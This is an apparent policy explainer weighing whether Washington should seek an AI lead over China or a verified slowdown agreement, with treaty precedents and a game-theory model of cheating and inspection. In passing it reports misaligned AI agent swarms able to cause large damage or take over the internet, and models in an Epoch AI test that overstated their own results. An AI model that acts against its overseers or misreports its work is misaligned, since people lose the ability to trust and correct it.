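Both camps say time is short, and each takes this as a reason for its own policy. The lead-first camp argues that if powerful AI is two years away, Washington should spend those years getting ahead instead of negotiating with China, which may never sign an agreement. The agreement-first camp doubts that anyone will learn to control superintelligence in two years, so it wants the two governments to agree to develop it more slowly.

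Either strategy has to be in place before AI becomes dangerous and stay in place until people know how to make AI safe.

### The dates behind the urgency

| Who | Date | What they expect by then | What they want first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March to September 2027 | Misaligned AI agents could take over the internet | Companies and governments slow the pace |
| Anthropic | 2028 | Transformative AI | Tighter controls on chips and distillation, starting in 2026 |
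| AI Futures Project staff | 2027 to 2030 | AI fully automates software engineering | Strict limits on American companies |
| AI Futures Project scenario | 2030 | Superintelligence, if nobody intervenes | A US–China deal in 2029 |
| MIRI | No date | Better algorithms make limits on compute useless | A halt that also covers research |

Anthropic thinks people will probably look back on 2026, which is nearly over, as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. In its hopeful scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Washington tightened its chip controls in November, but it has also approved large sales.

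Amodei's warnings have become more urgent. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) stated that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face case, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. It also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but only weeks later he backed one on condition that China joined.

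The dates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) refer to the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. The group is confident that strict limits would be good from about that point, but its members disagree about whether to impose them today.

MIRI's deadline depends on how quickly the compute needed to train AI models falls. Its draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips undeclared. In 2025, such a cluster would have needed about 20 years to train DeepSeek-V3 at DeepSeek's efficiency. If the compute required keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the same cluster could train an equally good model in about nine months by 2028. DeepSeek-V3 is not catastrophic, but further efficiency gains would let undeclared clusters train more capable models.

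### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

All the earlier dates in the table assume that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, and some of the most contradictory evidence comes from a single company.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

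The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because AI could help a company finish and release models sooner without yet changing the long-run trend in what the models can do. Still, the October report contains measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an overall judgment in an interview.

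In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of AI research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Neither came close, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

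Anthropic's figures look more dramatic. As Fudan University summarises them, the length of task that models can handle reliably has been doubling about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to around 12 hours. Mythos Preview also achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a test of code optimisation. These tasks have a clear measure of success, but Epoch AI's result suggests that models were much weaker at a different skill, deciding which research question to pursue.

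The companies hold much of the relevant information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore urges them to publish data on how much of their research they have automated, so that outsiders can model the trend. The evidence so far supports a large speed-up in coding and a smaller, uncertain one in research as a whole.

Forecasts of the next stage are just as uncertain. Gan cites projections by AI Futures Project staff of how long AI would take to go from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in every field. Their median estimates range from nine to 18 months. Their 90th percentile estimates, which they think there is only a 10% chance of exceeding, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so a government might have less than a year for that stage or more than a decade.

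### How long do agreements take?

In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) likewise describes governments as unable to keep up with AI. Past security agreements have taken from months to decades.

| Example | Start | Working | Time taken | Same pace from December 2026 |
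|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months | October 2027 |
| New START | Presidents agreed to negotiate, April 2009 | First inspections, April 2011 | 2 years | December 2028 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3½ years | Mid-2030 |
| INF Treaty | First talks, November 1981 | First inspections, July 1988 | 6½ years | Mid-2033 |
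| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years | About 2043 |

Among treaties with inspections, New START is the most encouraging case. At its pace, AI inspections would begin in December 2028, about when Kokotajlo expects AI to have fully automated AI research. But New START's negotiators could build on 15 years of inspections under an earlier treaty. The fastest treaty was the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, which negotiators finished in under two weeks after five years of failed talks on a complete ban. They did so largely by leaving out underground tests, because banning those would have required inspections.

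Verification equipment can take longer to prepare than the treaty text. The INF Treaty let American inspectors X-ray missile containers leaving a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. The inspectors arrived in July 1988 but did not start using their X-ray machine until early 1990. Estimates of the time needed to build AI verification hardware range from six months to a few years, so governments could add years to the process if they waited for a signed agreement before starting.

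Work on verification could start while the United States and China are still deciding whether they want a deal. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in AI capability.

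Kokotajlo offered a different precedent to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to wartime allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They began cooperating before they had a complete treaty, and their officials constantly discussed who would do what. They also kept spying on each other. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would look more like this than like a single signing ceremony. The example shows how fast rivals can cooperate, but these two had a common enemy that had already attacked one of them.

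American regulation might cover some of the delay in reaching an agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could order its own companies to stop improving their models almost immediately, for example by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would add at most a year or so, while an international agreement could add years or even decades. On that estimate, a domestic pause could cover at most about half the time New START took.

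The lead-first strategy can start faster, through export controls. The Commerce Department announced its first sweeping controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and they were fully in force within two weeks. But the strategy's results have been slow to appear, and the gap between American and Chinese models has averaged only about seven months since 2023.

### How long would an agreement hold?

The longer an agreement lasts, the more time a cheating country also has to catch up. Gan models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep doing safety research. The trailing country starts at the level the leader had reached six months earlier. If the trailing country cheats while the leader stands still, it needs 12 months to catch up.

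Catching up takes longer than the length of the gap because the trailing country gets most of its progress from the leader, by copying, distilling or stealing. In the model, this diffusion, as Gan calls it, initially supplies 81% of the trailing country's progress and closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the trailing country has to close the last part with its own research.

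That research speeds up as compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause and that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. Nobody's models improve during the pause and the visible gap stays at six months, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to use.

As a result, the response window shrinks. Gan measures it from the start of the cheating, so any delay in detection leaves less time to respond. The third column here assumes that inspectors take five months to notice.

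| Month of the pause when cheating begins | Months until the cheater draws level | Months left after detection | Is the agreement still worth its cost to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 7.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 5.3 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 2.1 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.7 | No |

The last column comes from comparing the cost of monitoring with the benefit of the agreement. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a joint race is worth 1, and undetected cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater. Gan measures monitoring by how often, on average, inspectors would find a continuing breach. With a window of *w* months, deterring a cheat requires at least 0.383/*w* findings a month, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. The number 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, where 2.2 is what a successful cheat gains over a joint race and 1.5 is what a cooperating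 country gains over one.

In the model, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. One finding a month would cost 27 on the same scale, so each country will pay for at most about 0.056 findings a month. That is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months long, and the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both countries would rather race.

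Changing the assumptions moves that date a long way:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries support the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

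Halving the cost of monitoring lets the countries buy twice as much of it, so they need a window of only 3.45 months. Doubling the cost means they need 13.79 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day. Matched safety research reduces the required window to 5.44 months. It makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspectors.

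None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and took the six- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model doesn't independently confirm them. The model also assumes that catching up with a paused rival is valuable in itself. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for the full three years while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than any human expert.

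Whether there is enough time also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. If Gan's game uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's example, a race from the first day has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than resume the race, so its threat to resume would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement loses support at month 10.4. If a race instead has a 28% chance of catastrophe, cooperation brings so little benefit that support lasts only until month 0.1.

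The speed of automated research, by contrast, hardly affects how long the agreement would last. If AI took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts, the agreement would last until month 19.1. Growing compute is therefore a concern even for someone who doubts that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts would last about 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring partly reflects the model's three-year pause, because near the end of that pause the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. A rough calculation with the same equations suggests that, in a longer pause, cheaper monitoring would sustain the agreement until about month 37, still almost two years short of the pause in Plan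 A.

Plan A could do worse than this because it would let other countries catch up before the long pause. If countries are equal, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs before it can exploit it. In Gan's model, the agreement is never worthwhile if a six-month lead is enough, but it lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs 12 months.

There are also reasons to expect Plan A to do better. By 2035 inspectors would have had years of practice, which should make monitoring cheaper. In Gan's model, a country that cheats can run its whole normal research programme in secret, with the benefit of all the growth in its compute. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a covert project would get much less of that growth. Plan A's threat to destroy the data centres built under the deal, which Gan's model doesn't include, could also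 take away much of the extra compute.

Freezing compute would address the problem more directly, since the window shrinks in the model only because research capacity grows. Gan's equations give a window that stays at about 15 months if the freeze starts on the first day, and at about 10 months if it starts after a year. Both are well above 6.89 months, so with the other assumptions unchanged, the agreement would no longer have an expiry date.

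If the chip supply were frozen but researchers kept finding more efficient methods, the same chips would become more useful every year. A covert project could use those methods and also add hidden chips while everyone else's supply stayed fixed. MIRI's draft is better equipped to prevent this because it restricts research and lets the Council cap chip production, although it doesn't require a complete freeze. Plan A does nearly the reverse of a chip freeze, slowing algorithmic progress while compute grows.

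In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one person who had worked on the scenario preferred a version that restricted the supply of compute, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms. This participant thought it would often gain 15 to 30 years. Hospitals, businesses and others who wanted to use existing models would have fewer chips. Governments could instead let companies add chips that can run models but not train them, if engineers could make that restriction hard to remove.

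### Would a lead last long enough?

A lead would also take time to build. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the gap would grow by only one month each month. If tighter controls cut China to half the American speed, the gap would grow by half a month each month. Starting from a seven-month gap in December 2026, the United States would reach the low end of Anthropic's target, 12 months, in October 2027 and the high end, 24 months, in October 2029. Controls that effective would therefore achieve only the lower target before 2028.

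Diffusion then erodes the lead. If the leader halted, copying alone would close half the gap in about six and a half months at Gan's assumed rate. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. These results suggest that either stopping distillation or controlling chips would add only a few months on its own. They don't prove that stopping distillation is more effective, because the two changes differ in size.

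If Washington stopped all copying, China would progress more slowly at first and the gap would probably widen. But China would then rely entirely on its own research, so its progress would no longer slow as it caught up, and a 12-month gap would allow a halt of only about 12 months.

Theft could shorten that time sharply. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet keep out the best foreign spies, so in an all-out race China might steal superhuman AI soon after American companies built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most. People who favor a democratic lead first could accept that argument without supporting a treaty.

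Whether 12 to 24 months would be enough depends on how hard the safety problems are. That span roughly matches the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the work would probably take more than a year, because developers may have to stop and restart several times before reaching superintelligence. Each halt uses up some of the lead. He expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

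The timing of a slowdown also matters. In Gan's baseline, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automated coding to surpassing top experts, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The AI Futures Project therefore wants AI development to slow most towards the end, ideally under a legal limit on the risk each company may create. Gan finds that this can backfire if China keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling on American companies reduces the danger from their own systems but raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because China catches up at the most dangerous stage.

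Spreading the delay out works better in the model. If American companies throughout spend 5% of their compute on making AI more capable, 25% on safety and the rest on customers, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. The AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated, which would protect the lead but accept more danger at the worst moment.

All of these percentages are also based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop its rival's. In that case, a 12-month American halt devoted to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If China instead continues to the same level with weaker safety research, the halt reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%. A 24-month pause by both countries reduces it further, to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes and to 79% if China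 then races to finish on its own.

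## Does a lead make an agreement with China more or less likely?

If an American lead made China more willing to sign an agreement, Washington could combine the two strategies by pulling ahead first and then negotiating from strength. But even very effective controls would take about ten months to build a 12-month lead and nearly three years to build a 24-month one. Waiting makes sense only if the lead improves the chance of a deal by more than the delay reduces it.

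Anthropic thinks a lead would make an agreement more likely. In a May 2026 paper, it expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities, and calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. In the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, the United States has leverage over China on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper doesn't explain how that leverage would produce an agreement.

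### How could a lead produce a deal?

McGuire ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China won't accept meaningful limits while it believes it can close a gap of about eight months. He would tighten export controls until the gap reached 18 or 24 months. If Beijing then saw American AI as a profound threat, he thinks it would welcome even modest limits on American systems. He also expects China to keep its side of the deal, for fear that superior American models would help Washington detect and punish a breach.

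A lead can make an agreement more likely in two ways. A trailing country gains more from a freeze, because it gives up a race it expects to lose. The leader also has more to offer or withhold, including chips, access to its models and restraint in its own development.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning a race is worth 100, losing it is worth 20, and racing carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Suppose also that the two countries could instead sign an agreement that preserves part of the American lead and is worth 90 to the United States and 50 to China. If the United States broke the agreement, China would get 10.

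| China's chance of winning a race | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Highest chance of American betrayal at which China would still sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 48 | 5% |
| 30% | 61 | 35 | 37% |
| 10% | 74 | 22 | 69% |

With an even chance of winning the race, China would sign only if it trusted Washington almost completely, but with a 10% chance it would sign even if it thought betrayal more likely than not. This is a good argument for negotiating from strength, provided Beijing agrees that its chances are that poor. But a wide lead also makes Washington more demanding. For the United States, an equal agreement worth 70 to each country would be better than racing in the first two rows but not in the third.

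People who agree that China is behind disagree about whether this makes it more willing to accept limits. McGuire expects China to refuse them because it hopes to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg think it wants arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues that China needs to negotiate now because it is vulnerable to American attack. China has sought talks and urged safety coordination, but it has not proposed a limit that would keep American models at their current level. This fits McGuire's account slightly better than Dodge and Hochberg's.

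### Why might a lead prevent one?

The leading country has less reason to stop. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models. According to Ferguson, Trump said the United States was leading everybody and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version in June. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he gave the same reason for his reluctance to add guardrails.

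A lead can help to obtain a treaty, but it can also replace one. A wider lead would make caution easier, as Anthropic could argue, but it would also make a treaty less necessary. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes how Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, came to take a treaty seriously in July 2026. He wanted the government to have time to vet dangerous models, but he feared that China would race ahead while American companies waited. He concluded that Washington would eventually need either a verifiable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war. With a two-year lead, Washington could spend months vetting a model without either.

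China might also reject an agreement that would keep it in second place. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If the United States offered to freeze AI development just after doubling or tripling its lead, the offer would look to them like another great power protecting its advantage.

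Promises to share the benefits later face a commitment problem. Aschenbrenner's plan was to secure the lead and then offer China a share of the gains in return for accepting rules. But by the time the share was due, the United States might be so strong that China could do nothing if it never received it. The more decisive the lead, the less China could rely on the promise. In the table, a weaker China will tolerate a higher chance of betrayal, but its weakness could also make betrayal more likely.

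The table also gives China only two choices, to race or to sign. Ferguson fears that China would instead act before the lead became overwhelming. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He thinks China's most obvious move would be against Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to resist.

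Ferguson therefore wants talks while China is behind, without first pushing it further behind. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance to stop other countries and groups from acquiring models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) had also urged President Trump to seek an AI deal with China and warned against "unmitigated confrontation".

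### Do export controls damage trust?

Chip controls have got in the way of talks. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the US sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who, McGuire says, complained about the controls. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) puts more of the blame on the mismatch between the delegations.

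The controls have not ended the talks, though. Xi was still calling for safety coordination in November, days after Washington had tightened the controls again. But Beijing gives up little by talking, and it might react differently to a demand for inspectors.

The controls have also affected China's chip industry less than critics suggest, at least so far. They probably made an existing aim more urgent. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, argues that the controls hardened Beijing's determination not to depend on foreign powers, but it also says self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing became a national goal in 2020, two years before the first sweeping controls on AI chips. Anthropic points out that China's main industrial plan and its state chip fund are older still.

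American export controls on chips may have weakened America's bargaining position sooner than they improved China's chipmaking. According to AsiaOne, China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, even though Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. Chinese companies still want American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying them "huge, really huge". But the Chinese government would decide whether to sign a treaty, and it seems willing to do without some of the chips its companies want.

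### What do earlier arms talks show?

Three attempts at arms control came at very different balances of power.

| Attempt | Balance of power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, signed February 1922 | Japan had a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain and could not outbuild them | Signed, with battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan |
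| Baruch Plan, proposed June 1946 | The United States had about nine atomic bombs, the Soviet Union none | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| Strategic arms limits, signed May 1972 | Near parity, with more Soviet missiles but more American warheads and bombers | Signed, with a cap on missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers |

The Baruch Plan is the clearest warning for those who want a lead first. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled. Each country proposed the order that protected it, and the American lead did not help resolve the dispute.

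The United States had also tried to preserve its nuclear monopoly by controlling uranium. It and Britain had begun buying up the world's supply during the war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with the help of uranium from Eastern Europe and bomb designs stolen by spies. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so chip controls could last longer. But an American lead in AI could likewise end sooner if model weights were stolen.

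Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945 and may have been unwilling to accept any plan that left him without one. The failure shows that a huge lead isn't enough to secure an agreement, but a better offer might still have succeeded.

The 1972 agreements support Ferguson's view that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic forces until it had caught up. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which refused. In 1972, when the two were near parity, the Soviet Union signed a freeze on missile launchers. Inspections had been another obstacle in 1964, but the 1972 freeze did not need inspectors because satellites could count the launchers.

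A country that is far behind can still sign a narrower agreement. McGuire notes that the hotline and the partial test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Fear of an accidental war seems to have mattered more than the balance of forces. He worries that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare, but he doesn't want to wait for an AI disaster to frighten them.

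One part of the 1972 deal supports the case for negotiating from strength. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had argued that missile defences were harmless because they saved lives. After the United States began a more advanced system, the Soviet government became much keener to limit such defences. President Richard Nixon had justified the American system partly as a bargaining chip, and it worked because he was prepared to trade most of it away.

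Nixon was less willing to bargain away missiles that carried several warheads, a technology in which the United States was ahead, and the agreement did not limit them. The Soviet Union began deploying its own within a few years, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, later regretted not thinking harder about the consequences. An American government might be similarly tempted to exempt automated AI research from a treaty, although both camps have most reason to fear that work.

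The Washington Naval Treaty is the best precedent for an unequal deal. Japan wanted 70% of American tonnage and accepted 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's cables and knew its negotiators could settle for less. Japan also knew it could not win a building race, and its navy was already taking about a third of the national budget.

Besides threatening to outbuild Japan, the Americans offered concessions. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which meant Japan could still defend its home waters with a fleet three-fifths the size of America's. The limits held until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

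Beijing might accept an unequal limit, as Tokyo did, if a country with the second-best AI models could still protect its computer networks and its nuclear deterrent. But if the best models could disable both, no ratio would be safe for the weaker country. The lead-first camp's claim that a lead in AI could be decisive is therefore a reason to doubt its expectation that China would settle for less.

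Parity also has drawbacks, since a country that cheats can overtake an equal sooner than it could overtake a leader. Parity in AI would also be harder to recognise than parity in missiles, because satellites can count launchers but can't measure an unreleased model's capabilities. Three cases are too few to show how China would behave, but in both agreements that succeeded, the United States gave up something valuable.

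### Can one programme pursue both?

The most developed attempt to combine the strategies is a list of 23 recommendations by Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, which Noahpinion published in August 2026. Seven would strengthen America's position against China, six would prepare for verification, and two concern diplomacy.

The plan would extend the American lead from about eight months to potentially more than two years. By its figures, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But American companies have only about ten times as much to use, because China buys, rents and smuggles foreign-made chips. Tighter controls could raise this advantage in usable computing power to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add seven more months, according to an industry estimate.

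At the same time, the consortium it proposes would develop ways to verify agreements. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world now work on this. The consortium would run a contest in which teams signed mock agreements about their chips and could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

Some measures would help both to preserve an American lead and to verify an agreement with China. A registry of who owns American chips and chips that report their location would both make smuggling harder now and give inspectors a starting count later. Intelligence on foreign data centres would help the United States enforce export controls and eventually look for covert projects. The United States could start on all of these measures before it has a two-year lead.

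Other measures conflict with each other. One recommendation would have American intelligence agencies target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and the laboratories' computer systems. Another would have American and Chinese officials discuss which verification technologies to use. Beijing could reasonably suspect that these talks were a cover for spying. The Cold War powers spied on each other and still signed treaties, but they limited what inspectors could see because they had the same suspicion about inspections.

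The programme acknowledges that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because China might steal the best model's weights and because training efficiency may be improving tenfold or more each year. It therefore recommends using the present dialogue to start work on joint guidelines for automated AI research. This would be a modest extension of the voluntary safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024.

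MIRI also relies on chip controls, but under its draft treaty a country could escape them by joining. Anthropic's paper names no concession that would exempt China, so its controls would slow China whether or not Beijing cooperated.

MIRI's draft agreement assumes that China has joined, but Washington could adapt it by announcing in advance which restrictions it would lift when China accepted inspectors. The restrictions would still slow China in the meantime, and Beijing would have something to gain by signing.

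### What could Washington offer Beijing?

The most valuable American concession would be a limit on American AI. McGuire expects even a modest limit would appeal to China if it were far behind. This is also the concession President Trump seems least willing to make.

Chips are the obvious alternative, but many people oppose offering them to China. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any trade in which China gets better chips in return for restricting its freely downloadable models. They want officials to exchange testing methods, with each country acting on what it learns for its own reasons, and they don't think the talks should aim at a binding treaty. Their template is the 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons, which neither country made conditional on the other. This approach can work despite a good deal of distrust, but it can't produce restraint that a country would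 accept only if its rival did too, such as a halt in frontier AI.

McGuire also wants the dialogue to exclude export controls, which is hard to reconcile with his use of them as leverage. If China cannot get the controls eased by signing, they put pressure on it without giving it a reason to agree. Before the May summit, an opinion article in Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, explicitly urged President Trump to use America's control over inputs China needs as leverage for a narrow framework on AI weapons and runaway systems, while competing without restraint on everything else.

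The political scientist William Norris, whose work the China Focus essay applies to trade, gives three conditions for economic pressure to succeed. The target must need the goods more than the seller needs the sale, it must have no good substitute, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. Advanced chips largely meet the first two conditions for now. Asking China to accept a narrow rule on runaway AI might meet the third, but asking it to accept permanent inferiority would not.

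Washington could sell chips to China with less risk under a verified agreement than it can today, because inspectors could check that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. The chips could serve hospitals and businesses from monitored data centres, and Washington could release them in instalments as inspections succeeded.

Beijing would want protection against a sudden loss of access to chips. Renting it chips in American-controlled data centres would let Washington switch them off, which would reassure the American side but worry the Chinese. Putting the chips on Chinese soil would ease Beijing's concern but weaken Washington's control. Carrying out the deal in instalments would limit how much either side could lose if the other broke it.

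Access to American models would be harder to include in an agreement. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite an analyst who calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Security assurances might matter more to Beijing than chips or models. The fortification clause helped make second place tolerable for Japan in 1922. An equivalent today might be a promise not to use AI against China's nuclear command systems, though nobody has shown how to verify such a promise.

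Chips also lose value as a concession the longer Washington waits, because China makes more of its own each year. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any deal, cite estimates that the West's hold over the AI supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. Export controls might widen the gap between American and Chinese models during that time, even as relief from them becomes worth less to China.

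## Which disagreement divides the two camps?

Both camps fear advanced AI, and neither simply trusts Beijing. Three common explanations for why they still favor different strategies are that they disagree about whether inspectors could catch cheating, what China intends, or how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of which disagreement matters most. If the main obstacle to an agreement is verification, credible inspection plans should persuade advocates of a democratic lead, but they should have little effect if the obstacle is China's intentions. If the camps disagree mainly about time, their positions should converge as their forecasts do.

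### What have the leading figures said?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the most pessimistic. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is hard to place in either camp. The table compares them with five others. "Unknown" means that the statements compared don't show the person's view, though the person may well have one.

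| | Verification | Chinese intentions | Time | Danger of AI itself | Danger of authoritarian power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Weapons treaties offer some precedent, but force may be necessary | Any government that understood the danger would comply | Eighty more years might be enough | Present methods would kill everyone | Nobody would gain dominance |
| MIRI's governance team | Secret data centres are the hardest problem | Unknown | A race leaves a couple of months for safety | Catastrophe is the most likely outcome | A race could leave one to ten people in control |
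| Kokotajlo | Feasible in 6 to 18 months | China has a selfish reason for restraint | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028 | Loss of control is more likely than not in a race | Fears concentrated power in any country |
| Hendrycks | Unknown | Rivals would sabotage a rush to superintelligence | Unknown | Extinction risk should be a global priority | Unknown |
| Bengio | Needs more research | Unknown | Unknown | Extinction risk should be a global priority | Unknown |
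| Amodei | An enforceable agreement is very hard | China is very unlikely to join a pause | Powerful AI in a year or two | A serious risk, but not the most likely outcome | Repression could become permanent |
| Hassabis | Unknown | Unknown | An even chance of human-level AI by 2030 | Very tractable, given enough time | Unknown |

Hendrycks's row draws on his paper about deterrence, and Bengio's on the 2024 Venice statement, which he signed. In May 2023, Hendrycks, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Accepting the danger in principle therefore doesn't place someone in either camp.

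### What did company leaders ask for in 2026?

At a World Economic Forum session in Davos on 20 January, summarised in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years, and said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied, according to the Forum's transcript, that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get. He added that if Washington stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

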